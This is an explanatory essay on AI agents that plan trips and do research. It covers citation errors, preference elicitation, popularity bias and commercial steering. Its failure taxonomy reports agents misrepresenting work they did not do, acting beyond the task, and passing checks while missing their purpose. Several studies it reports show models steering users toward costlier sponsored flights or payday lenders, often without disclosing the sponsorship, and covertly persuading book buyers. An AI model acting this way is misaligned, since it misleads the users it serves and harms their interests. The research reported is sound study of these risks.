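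Cases like these show that AI can mislead travellers, sometimes dangerously, but not how often it does. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many people planned trips with AI and how many of those trips went wrong. It would also help to know how often guidebooks and friends give bad directions. News coverage can make AI's advice look worse or better than it is. Reporters are more likely to cover a trip to an imaginary canyon than the many trips that went fine, but they also don't cover minor failures such as a dull hotel, and the guest may never learn that there was a better one nearby.

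Ynet's *Tourists traveled to paradise hot springs in Tasmania* quotes Anne Hardy, a tourism professor, as saying that about 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain at least one error. Most of the facts in these itineraries may still be right. If an itinerary contains 30 facts and each is right 93% of the time, it will contain at least one error about 89% of the time. The errors could range from an old ticket price to a mountain that doesn't exist, so the figure means little unless we know how serious they were and which models made them.

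### Citations in research reports

Early chatbots often invented references. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. In the same year, William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. The older model, GPT-3.5, fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Those models wrote without searching for sources.

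Fabricated references have also appeared in published research. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported finding them in about 50 of the 4,841 papers (about 1%) accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The finding shows that fabricated references can get past expert reviewers, but the 1% isn't an error rate for research agents, because nobody knows how many of the authors used one.

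Research agents search before they write, which should make them less likely to invent sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations that agents produced while working on unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones didn't support the claim they were attached to. Among the models audited, DeepSeek-V4 almost never invented a source, but 13.1% of the time it cited one that didn't support its claim. For Qwen3.6, that rate was 20.2%.

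At that rate, a report with 40 citations would have about six that don't support what it says. A reader who only checks that each link works would find almost nothing wrong. To find the six, they would have to read the sources, which is the work they wanted the agent to do. The rate may be lower for easier questions, because an agent working on an unsolved problem will often fail to find a paper that says exactly what it needs.

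Other audits give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by leading commercial models and research agents were fabricated. It also describes an earlier test of whether cited pages supported the claims, in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research to 94% for Claude with search. OpenAI released deep research in February 2025, so its score may not reflect the current version. The audits covered different models, subjects and types of citation, so none of these figures is a general error rate for research agents.

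*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence that supports it. Readers could then check claims much more quickly, because they could go straight to the relevant passage. But the links wouldn't show what the agent left out, so a report could pass a citation audit even if it omitted the best study.

### Where machines match experts

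AI systems now match very good human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has people and AI bots estimate the probability of future events, then scores them once the outcome is known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

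Choosing the right bot still matters. A team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in late August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

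The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own test (superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record), but not everyone is convinced that this counts as judgement. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases, and that the systems may be copying the odds on prediction markets. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It won't matter much to many users, though. A traveller who wants to know whether a flight will be cancelled needs an accurate probability, and won't mind if it came from a database.

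AI also does well at some decisions that scientists make. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out, and the model used the result to decide what to try next. Everyone used the same coding agent, so a model couldn't score higher by being a better programmer. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

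The best expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the size of the model's lead is uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback. A model could run an experiment, see its score and change course, which is harder when the result takes years or nobody agrees on what counts as success.

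Models have done less well where there is no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), while the estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI research proposals with the papers that scientists went on to publish. The AI proposals matched the scientists' broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches.

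These results are harder to interpret than a forecasting score. When a model and the experts prefer different proposals, the model may have worse judgement, or it may have noticed something the experts missed. Agreement with experts is the best available measure, but by that measure a model with better judgement than the experts would look worse than them.

Choosing a holiday has the same difficulty. Some parts can be scored, such as the price, the chance of a delay and whether the museum opens on Mondays, and an agent could well be better than its user at all of them. But no score settles whether the whole trip was the right one. A traveller who goes to Lisbon once and stays in one hotel never finds out what the other hotel would have been like. If they come home happy, the agent may have chosen well, or the weather may have been good. Without a score for the whole trip, an agent's success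 at forecasting is weak evidence that it chooses holidays well. The lack of a score is no reason to think that people choose better, because human travel agents have the same problem.

A large booking site could get some better evidence by letting an agent choose the hotel for a random half of a group of willing customers, letting the other half choose for themselves, and asking everyone a month later how satisfied they were. With enough customers, the weather and other luck would average out. The site would learn whether the agent chooses better on average than people do, but a customer who prefers quiet to a view would still not know whether it chooses well for them.

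## What does an agent not know about the person it acts for?

An agent needs information about a particular person to choose well for them, and some of it is hard to get. The user may have wishes they haven't mentioned or haven't formed yet. Other facts, such as how tired they are on the second afternoon of a trip, exist only once the trip has begun.

### Wishes the user did not state

People leave things out of a request because they forget them, think them obvious, or can't put them into words. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed nine professional travel agents and eight frequent travellers, and had the travellers plan a trip with Google's Gemini and with Tripadvisor. One traveller knew what kind of hotel she liked but found the idea too abstract to turn into keywords. Another was going to a conference, and Gemini scheduled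 leisure activities during the sessions. A third mentioned an interest in museums and got four museum visits in three days. The tools have improved since the interviews in 2024, but people probably still leave as much out of their requests.

When a user leaves a wish unstated, an agent may choose differently than the user would, without anything looking wrong. Suppose an agent compares two hotels, each with a score out of ten for price and for quiet. The agent gives price a weight of 0.7 and quiet a weight of 0.3, but the user, who sleeps lightly, would have given them 0.4 and 0.6.

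| | Price | Quiet | Total with the agent's weights | Total with the user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Hotel B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

The agent books hotel A, but the user would have preferred hotel B. The choice between them changes at a price weight of 0.6, so a small error in estimating how much the user cares about price was enough to pick the wrong one. The agent can truthfully report that hotel A is cheap, well within budget and available on the right dates. That report gives the user no reason to ask about hotel B, so when a bar across the street keeps them awake, they may well blame the hotel rather than the agent's choice.

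An agent that lacks a fact about a person can do as much damage as one that misjudges how much they value something. In Project Deal, a trading experiment with AI agents, one agent bought its user a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents find out what users leave unsaid. A language model plays a traveller who needs, for example, a flight and a hotel. The traveller has a list of preferences and reveals them gradually, only through hints. A traveller who wants a direct flight talks about keeping a tight schedule. The agent can ask questions and search a set of invented options before naming its picks.

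The agents were poor at drawing out users' preferences by asking. Claude Sonnet 4 did best when agents could pick only one option per booking, but its questions drew out just 26% of the preferences. GPT-4o named a suitable option for 36% of bookings when it had to pick one, and for 73% when it could offer several. Some of that gap exists because more picks mean more chances to be right, but it also suggests how much a user can lose by delegating the choice instead of picking from a shortlist.

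Later models handle unstated wishes better. *AcCoRD* (2026) builds its travel tasks on those from *UserBench*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models it tested, scored 0.88 out of 1 on firm wishes that the simulated traveller would reveal if asked. But it satisfied every preference in only 21% of the travel tasks, which had about 11 preferences each. Newer models are now available, so current agents may do better.

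### Wishes the user has not formed yet

From the 1970s, psychologists collected evidence that people often work out what they want while choosing, whereas economists traditionally assume that a buyer already has a ranking of all the options and picks the top one. Payne, Bettman and Johnson set out the psychologists' "constructive" view of choice in *Behavioral Decision Research* (1992), and Slovic reviewed the experiments behind it in *The Construction of Preference* (1995).

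Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when they had to choose between the bets, but about 88% put the higher price on the long shot when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

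A question about road safety produced a larger gap. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that made the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic concluded that when decisions are complex or unfamiliar, people form their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list", and that how they are asked affects which preferences they form.

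*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) made the same argument about shoppers. Two travellers whom Sun and colleagues interviewed formed wishes while planning that they could not have put in their first request. One saw a picture of red maple leaves while browsing ideas for Japan and began looking for places that would still have autumn colour on her dates. The other, a parent, crossed a restaurant off a list of child-friendly ones after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever visited.

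Delegation cuts this process short. A user might honestly say that price matters most, which the agent translates into a weight of 0.7. If they had compared the hotels themselves, they might have read three complaints about the bar across the street and lowered the weight to 0.4. The agent follows its instructions and books hotel A, and the user never sees the reviews, because they used an agent to avoid reading them. The same can happen in research. Someone who receives a finished report on standing desks may not realise that they really want to know about exercise, which they might have discovered halfway through doing the reading themselves.

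A good objection to this is that if the wish didn't exist before the comparison, the agent can't have overlooked it, and the user might have been happy with hotel A. This is fairly convincing for matters of pure taste, because a traveller who never saw the maple leaves wouldn't have missed them. It is less convincing for quiet, because a light sleeper will sleep badly in hotel A whether or not they thought about noise while booking, and comparing hotels is one of the ways people remember such facts about themselves.

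In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue that people construct their preferences when a product is new to them and develop stable ones as they gain experience. They paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and payment. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, some heard them, and some chose between pairs. Preferences settled fastest among students whose choices involved real trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more money. Someone who flies the same route every month therefore loses little by letting an agent choose the flight, but may lose more by letting it plan a first trip to Lisbon. If an agent always makes the trade-offs, the person's preferences may also take longer to settle.

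*AcCoRD* includes wishes that the simulated user forms only after the agent mentions something relevant. A runner, for example, doesn't know that shoes can contain carbon-fibre plates until the agent describes a pair that does. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 on firm unstated wishes but only 0.23 on wishes that the agent had to trigger. The gap was smaller in the travel tasks, at 0.88 against 0.65. The agent has to show the user something to uncover these wishes, because the user can't yet answer direct questions about them.

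Instructing agents to think about what they didn't know made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in 19% of travel tasks with the instruction and 21% without it. The weakest model, Llama 3.1, asked so many questions that it completed only 23% of its travel tasks, down from 96%.

### Facts that turn up on the spot

Some information doesn't exist when the agent makes the plan, such as whether it will rain on the day of the boat trip, how long the queue will be, or whether the children will be in a bad mood. Experienced travellers deal with this by leaving decisions open. One traveller whom Sun and colleagues interviewed had stopped choosing restaurants in advance after long waits on an earlier trip, and preferred to look around nearby when she was hungry. A travel agent prepared alternatives for her groups so that nobody had to do everything on the list. The AI tools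 sometimes produced rigid itineraries, although the researchers didn't follow anyone on an actual trip.

Older recommendation software has the same weakness. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026) notes that many algorithms don't account for changes in what tourists want during a trip. An agent on the traveller's phone could do better by monitoring the weather forecast and train times and suggesting a new plan. *Trip+* tests agents on a similar task by changing constraints and conditions during the conversation. But an agent won't know that everyone is tired unless somebody tells it, and a new plan is of little use if the agent has already bought non-refundable tickets.

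Leaving decisions open also has drawbacks. Refundable rooms often cost more, and one human travel agent told Sun and colleagues that he settles bookings with limited places early, before they sell out or become more expensive. An AI agent therefore has to judge which decisions can wait, and that depends on how likely this traveller is to change their mind.

### What users report going wrong

Two research teams classified failures of delegation in 2026, using very different records. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI. They drew up categories by reading posts, used a language model to look for categories they had missed, and then had the model label the whole collection. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. These failures fall into 23 categories and seven groups.

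| Group | Share of failures | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | The agent ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports work it didn't do |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | The agent acts outside the task or without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent is overconfident or flatters the user |
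| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The agent passes a check but misses its purpose |

No category covers an agent that followed its instructions but picked the wrong hotel. This is partly because the largest communities discuss programming, and partly because people can only complain about failures they notice.

Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of failures from every category. Users expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Before reading the descriptions, only 36 of the 73 could recall a specific failure. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A slightly unsuitable hotel would probably be even harder to notice and remember, so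 a lack of complaints is weak evidence that agents understand what their users want.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, read the source reports for 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. They sorted the failures into 12 types, which arise during the interaction, once something has gone wrong, or over time. All 12 types occurred both when the user took part at each step (453 incidents) and when the agent worked largely alone (242). The agent did more than the user had asked in 261 incidents, including the one in which Operator bought the eggs. Over time, an agent can also drift away from what the user currently wants, or keep using access that the user gave it for an earlier purpose.

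These databases contain cases that attracted public attention, and Wang and colleagues count chatbots and voice assistants as agents. Their figures therefore don't show how often agents fail.

### Why many users get the same answer

When an agent doesn't know what a user wants, a sensible guess is whatever most people want. Suppose 60% of travellers prefer a central hotel and 40% prefer a quiet one further out. An agent that knows nothing else about its users will be right most often if it always books the central hotel, which suits 60% of them. If it booked central hotels for a random 60% of users and quiet ones for the rest, it would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So an agent that makes the best guess for each person will book central hotels for everyone, including the 40% who would prefer a quiet one.

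Some models recommend popular places even when users ask them not to. *SynthTRIPs* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, with web search, as a recommender of European cities. On average, 79% of the cities it named were very popular, compared with 77% when the request asked for less popular cities. It suggested Budapest and Prague for a request that Ioannina in Greece would have suited. The model is now old, and the figures come from a preliminary analysis.

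Newer studies of restaurant recommendations found similar results. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) compared AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars with a complete list of the venues in the market, and found that popularity affected which ones the AI named. The paper discloses that its funder has a commercial interest in the subject. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) found that models leave some venues out altogether. Giving GPT-4o-mini a list of real venues stopped it from inventing places, but it still left out many of the listed venues. The recommendations also varied with the user's demographic profile, so a model may be relying on the typical taste of the user's group instead of the typical taste of everyone.

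Language models may still be an improvement on older recommendation systems, which learn from past visits, so popular places collect more visits and then more recommendations. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that language models often favour popular items less than the older systems do, though they can also amplify the bias. But the older systems usually show a list, so a user can scroll past the famous places, which isn't possible when an agent books a single restaurant.

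An agent's lack of context about a user does more harm when the user hands over more of the choice. Guidebooks also send people to the same places, and are written without any knowledge of the individual reader, but readers still compare the options, discover what they want as they read, and choose for themselves.

Human travel agents are a closer comparison, because they too start out knowing little about a new client. Sun and colleagues interviewed agents who said that clients often ignored their forms, so the agents found other ways to learn about their clients. One asked about memorable past trips, and when a client described a dinner in Paris, she inferred that food mattered to them. Another asked clients who liked hiking whether they meant paved paths or mountain trails. The agents also told clients when a plan wouldn't work, such as a four-day visit to the Maldives. The researchers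 had invited agents with good online reviews, so the average human agent may ask less. An AI agent could ask the same questions.

### What filling the gaps costs

Answering clarifying questions takes effort, which the user hoped to save by using an agent. An agent can reduce that effort by asking only when the answer could change its choice. In the hotel example, an agent that is confident the user's weight on price is between 0.65 and 0.9 needn't ask, because hotel A wins throughout that range. If the weight could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, one question may be worth the interruption. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests this skill by separating details that an agent could work out from the user's history from those that only the user can supply. Needless questions seem to be a minor nuisance, since users in the study by Mittal and colleagues rated their seriousness at 1.9 out of 5, among the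 lowest scores of any failure.

The form of the question also matters. The experiments Slovic reviewed suggest that asking for the highest acceptable price may reveal different preferences from asking which of two hotels someone prefers. Showing two hotels can also help the user discover what they want. In the tests in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), the agent can ask about preferences or show one or two itineraries for feedback. Showing options takes more of the user's time than asking a simple question, but it is probably the better use of that time when the trip is unfamiliar.

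An agent that remembers a user's past choices can infer their preferences without asking. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) tests whether agents can plan a trip from a record of what the user has done, with no stated preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that learned from people's written instructions with one that learned from their choices. For about three-quarters of people, choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as instructions did. But when people chose which agent to delegate to, only 56% picked the more accurate one, a rate the researchers couldn't distinguish from guessing.

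An agent's memory of past choices can hold people to old habits. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision and then returned to where they had started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A booking may therefore reflect preferences that the person held only briefly. It may also reflect a travelling companion's taste. Once a person delegates decisions, the agent's own choices enter the record too. If it books three cheap, noisy hotels and the user doesn't complain, the history will appear to show that the user likes cheap hotels and doesn't mind noise. Memory is safest for routine purchases that the user once made personally and often.

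Access to mail and calendars supplies facts that people forget to mention. Gemini could have found the times of the conference sessions in a calendar. But this access also puts people's privacy at risk. In a study by Mittal and colleagues, 14 people rated the exposure of information. Only one had experienced it, but as a group they rated its seriousness 4.1 out of 5, one of the two highest scores. Access can also last longer than it should. Wang and colleagues cite Microsoft's Copilot, which kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 software projects after their owners had made them private.

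In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, worries about privacy varied from one area of life to another but didn't predict how much automation people wanted once the researchers had allowed for other factors. People may think the convenience is worth the loss of privacy, or they may not have considered how much an inbox contains, including messages from friends who never agreed to let an agent read them. Users can often share much less. For example, an agent planning a trip around a conference needs to know which hours are taken, and a calendar that shows only free and busy times is enough for that.

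## Whose interests shape what the agent picks?

An AI agent could have complete information about a traveller and still book the wrong hotel because the company that runs it earns more from that booking. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the options and may gain from a choice that is bad for the principal. In this older sense, the "agent" behind a booking assistant is the company, because it receives the commission.

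Estate agents are a well-studied case. In the United States they usually earn a percentage of the sale price, so holding out for another $10,000 might bring the agent about $150 for weeks of extra work. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses they owned. The agents left their own houses on the market about ten days longer and got 3.7% more for them.

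A booking platform can also be tempted to steer travellers towards hotels that earn it more. Suppose one hotel in Lisbon costs 100 euros a night and pays the platform 15% commission, while another costs 120 euros and pays 20%. For three nights, the platform earns 45 euros from the first hotel and 72 from the second, so sending the traveller to the second earns it 27 euros more and costs the traveller 60 more. The second hotel may also be quieter, so the agent can give an honest reason for choosing it, and the traveller can't tell whether the agent chose it for the quiet or the commission.

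Human travel agents have long earned commissions, so this conflict of interest predates AI. But a company can steer an AI agent in ways that customers are unlikely to notice. It can reorder the search results the agent receives, or write its preferences into the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally can't see. The owners of the websites where the agent shops also have their own interests.

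### Which assistants carry advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October they ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026) reports that they appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on Plus, Pro or Enterprise. When the ads launched, people on the Free plan could turn them off by accepting fewer messages a day.

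*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, though it does use the conversation to choose which ads to show. An outside audit found that ChatGPT puts ads below its reply, separate from the text. These ads are much more like ads beside search results than sponsored recommendations, where the system itself favours an option because a seller has paid for it. The separation may be harder to keep in "business-sponsored agents", which 凤凰网 reports OpenAI started testing with some American advertisers in September.

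Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, and selects them using both the query and the generated answer. Microsoft sells ads designed for its assistant, Copilot. Meta personalises ads across its apps using what people tell its AI features. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

The best argument for advertising is that it funds access for people who can't or won't subscribe. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI put its ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August and said ads help keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. Ji and colleagues found more mixed effects in a mathematical model of a platform with no competitors. Advertising can fund a useful service for people who would otherwise get none, but the platform also makes its middle plans worse, which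 lets it charge more for the plan without ads. Some paying users therefore lose even though they never see an ad.

Ji and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to let an assistant personalise its help. That reaction is reasonable, but it would leave the agent with less of the context it needs to choose well.

### Models that recommend the dearer flight

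*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models favour a sponsor when a company asks them to. Each of 23 models acted as a booking assistant on a flight website. The system prompt named some airlines that paid the site extra commission and encouraged the model to prioritise them, but didn't order it to. A user then asked for help choosing a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at about half the price.

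Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models also recommended it more often to users who seemed well off, based on details such as their job. The average rate was 64.1% for these users and 48.6% for users who seemed poor.

To find out what drove the choice, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted an equation for the log-odds of a sponsored recommendation (the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't):

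log-odds = α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The number α measures the model's general tendency to favour sponsors, β the weight it gives to the extra cost relative to the user's wealth, and γ the weight it gives to the commission. Most models responded to the user's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission.

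A later replication with GPT-3.5, an old model, showed this more clearly. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. So the model was following a general instruction to favour sponsors, not maximising the company's profit, and it recommended the sponsored flight less often when the customer couldn't afford it. This makes access to a user's inbox more worrying, because the old receipts that help an agent learn someone's taste in hotels also show how much they can be talked into spending.

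In a second test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored flight at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the least biased models in the first test, almost never disclosed it.

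The models were partly just doing what the website asked, as a shop assistant would, but a user who thinks the assistant works for them would still be wrong. The experiment is not evidence that any real travel company writes such prompts. When the system prompt told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often above 90% of the time.

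### What a user can do about it

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment in May with ten models whose weights anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the other between $500 and $700. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. This figure is imprecise because another language model graded the replies. With two other graders, the rates for the same replies were 65% and 71%.

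They then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The most effective was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this request, the rate fell to 1.0% for the ten models, and from 53.0% to zero for the two from OpenAI. Telling the model to ignore any instruction to favour sponsors reduced the rate for the ten models to 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20.1%.

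The title overstates the table's effect, since the same request also told the model to choose by price. A request to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, with no table, worked nearly as well, at 2.4%. In both cases the user had already decided how to weigh the options, and the model only had to look up the details. Deciding how to weigh the options is easy when two flights differ mainly in price. It is harder for a hotel, where the user may want the agent's help because they don't know how much to pay for quiet.

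Another test involved a user in financial distress and an assistant told to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models named such lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 95.8% of theirs. Maier and colleagues point out that someone in that position is unlikely to compare offers, so advice about clever prompts won't protect them. The researchers tested only two of the 23 models in the original experiment, both now old, and newer models may refuse more often.

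A company might also influence the question an assistant asks before a recommendation, rather than the recommendation itself. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the other pair is better on the feature the user cares about most, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully answers "comfort", and a second system, which has no information about the sponsorship, sensibly recommends the sponsored pair.

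In 40 simulated cases, questions designed to help the sponsor raised its share of recommendations from 40% to 70%. Telling the assistant only that the platform would benefit changed nothing, so someone had to instruct it to ask such questions. The users and products were invented, but the example shows why a conversation can look fair to a user who reads it afterwards.

### How well a persuasive chatbot works on people

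The flight experiments measured what models recommend, but people might ignore a bad recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether they do, using two preregistered experiments (with plans and predictions published before data collection) on 2,012 American e-book readers. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers chose a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

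Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether the system had promoted any books, and which ones. The detection score below is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

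| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

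Chatting with the model made little difference until the researchers told it to persuade. The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be chance, and so is the effect of the warning and labels. The models praised sponsored books heavily, but participants were most likely to choose one when the model added caveats to the other books or described them in a perfunctory way, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't disclose that.

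Salvi and colleagues found no evidence that people valued the promoted books less. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In the groups that a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, so most of those who had kept it still did.

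The researchers take this as a sign that the models created real conviction, but the choice may have mattered little to readers. Each time the chatbot searched, it received the five books that best matched the request, one of them chosen at random to be sponsored. The sponsored book was about as good a match as the others, so readers lost little by switching to it. The books also cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of people preferred a single dollar, so many of them can't have cared much which book they got. If a hotel pays to appear because few people would choose it otherwise, the guest may lose much more.

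Most participants who faced an openly persuasive chatbot chose what it promoted, even though they could read the descriptions and say no. An agent that books on its own could choose a promoted option without having to persuade the user.

### When the shop does the steering

Even an agent that takes no money from sellers would have to shop on websites that do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to measure how page layout affects an agent's choice. The agent saw eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so a product's quality can't explain why its position or label mattered.

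They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model. It gives each product *j* a score *U*ⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The probability that the agent picks that product is then

*P*(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row rather than the bottom added 1.224 to a product's score, which multiplied its odds of being picked over any given rival by about 3.4 (exp(1.224)). If eight products differed only in their row, each one in the top row would be picked 19.3% of the time and each one in the bottom row 5.7%.

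In the same model, the effect of price for Claude Sonnet 4 was −1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. A seller who moved to the top row could therefore multiply the price by exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, and remain equally attractive to the agent. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the top row, but it favoured the first column most, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

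These agents had no instructions about what the user wanted, so position probably mattered more than it would with a detailed request. They also chose from a single page without opening any product. The models date from 2025, and one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash during the study shifted its choices from the bottom row toward the top.

With position held constant, agents were less likely to buy a product labelled "Sponsored". The chance of a sale fell, for example, from 10% to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" label raised it to 24.3% and 42.6% respectively. The store chooses which products get that label, and could choose the ones that make it the most money. Advertisers also pay for a good position, not just a label. A sponsored product in the top row still has about three times the odds of an identical unlabelled product in the bottom row (exp(1.224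 − 0.135), using the estimates for Claude Sonnet 4).

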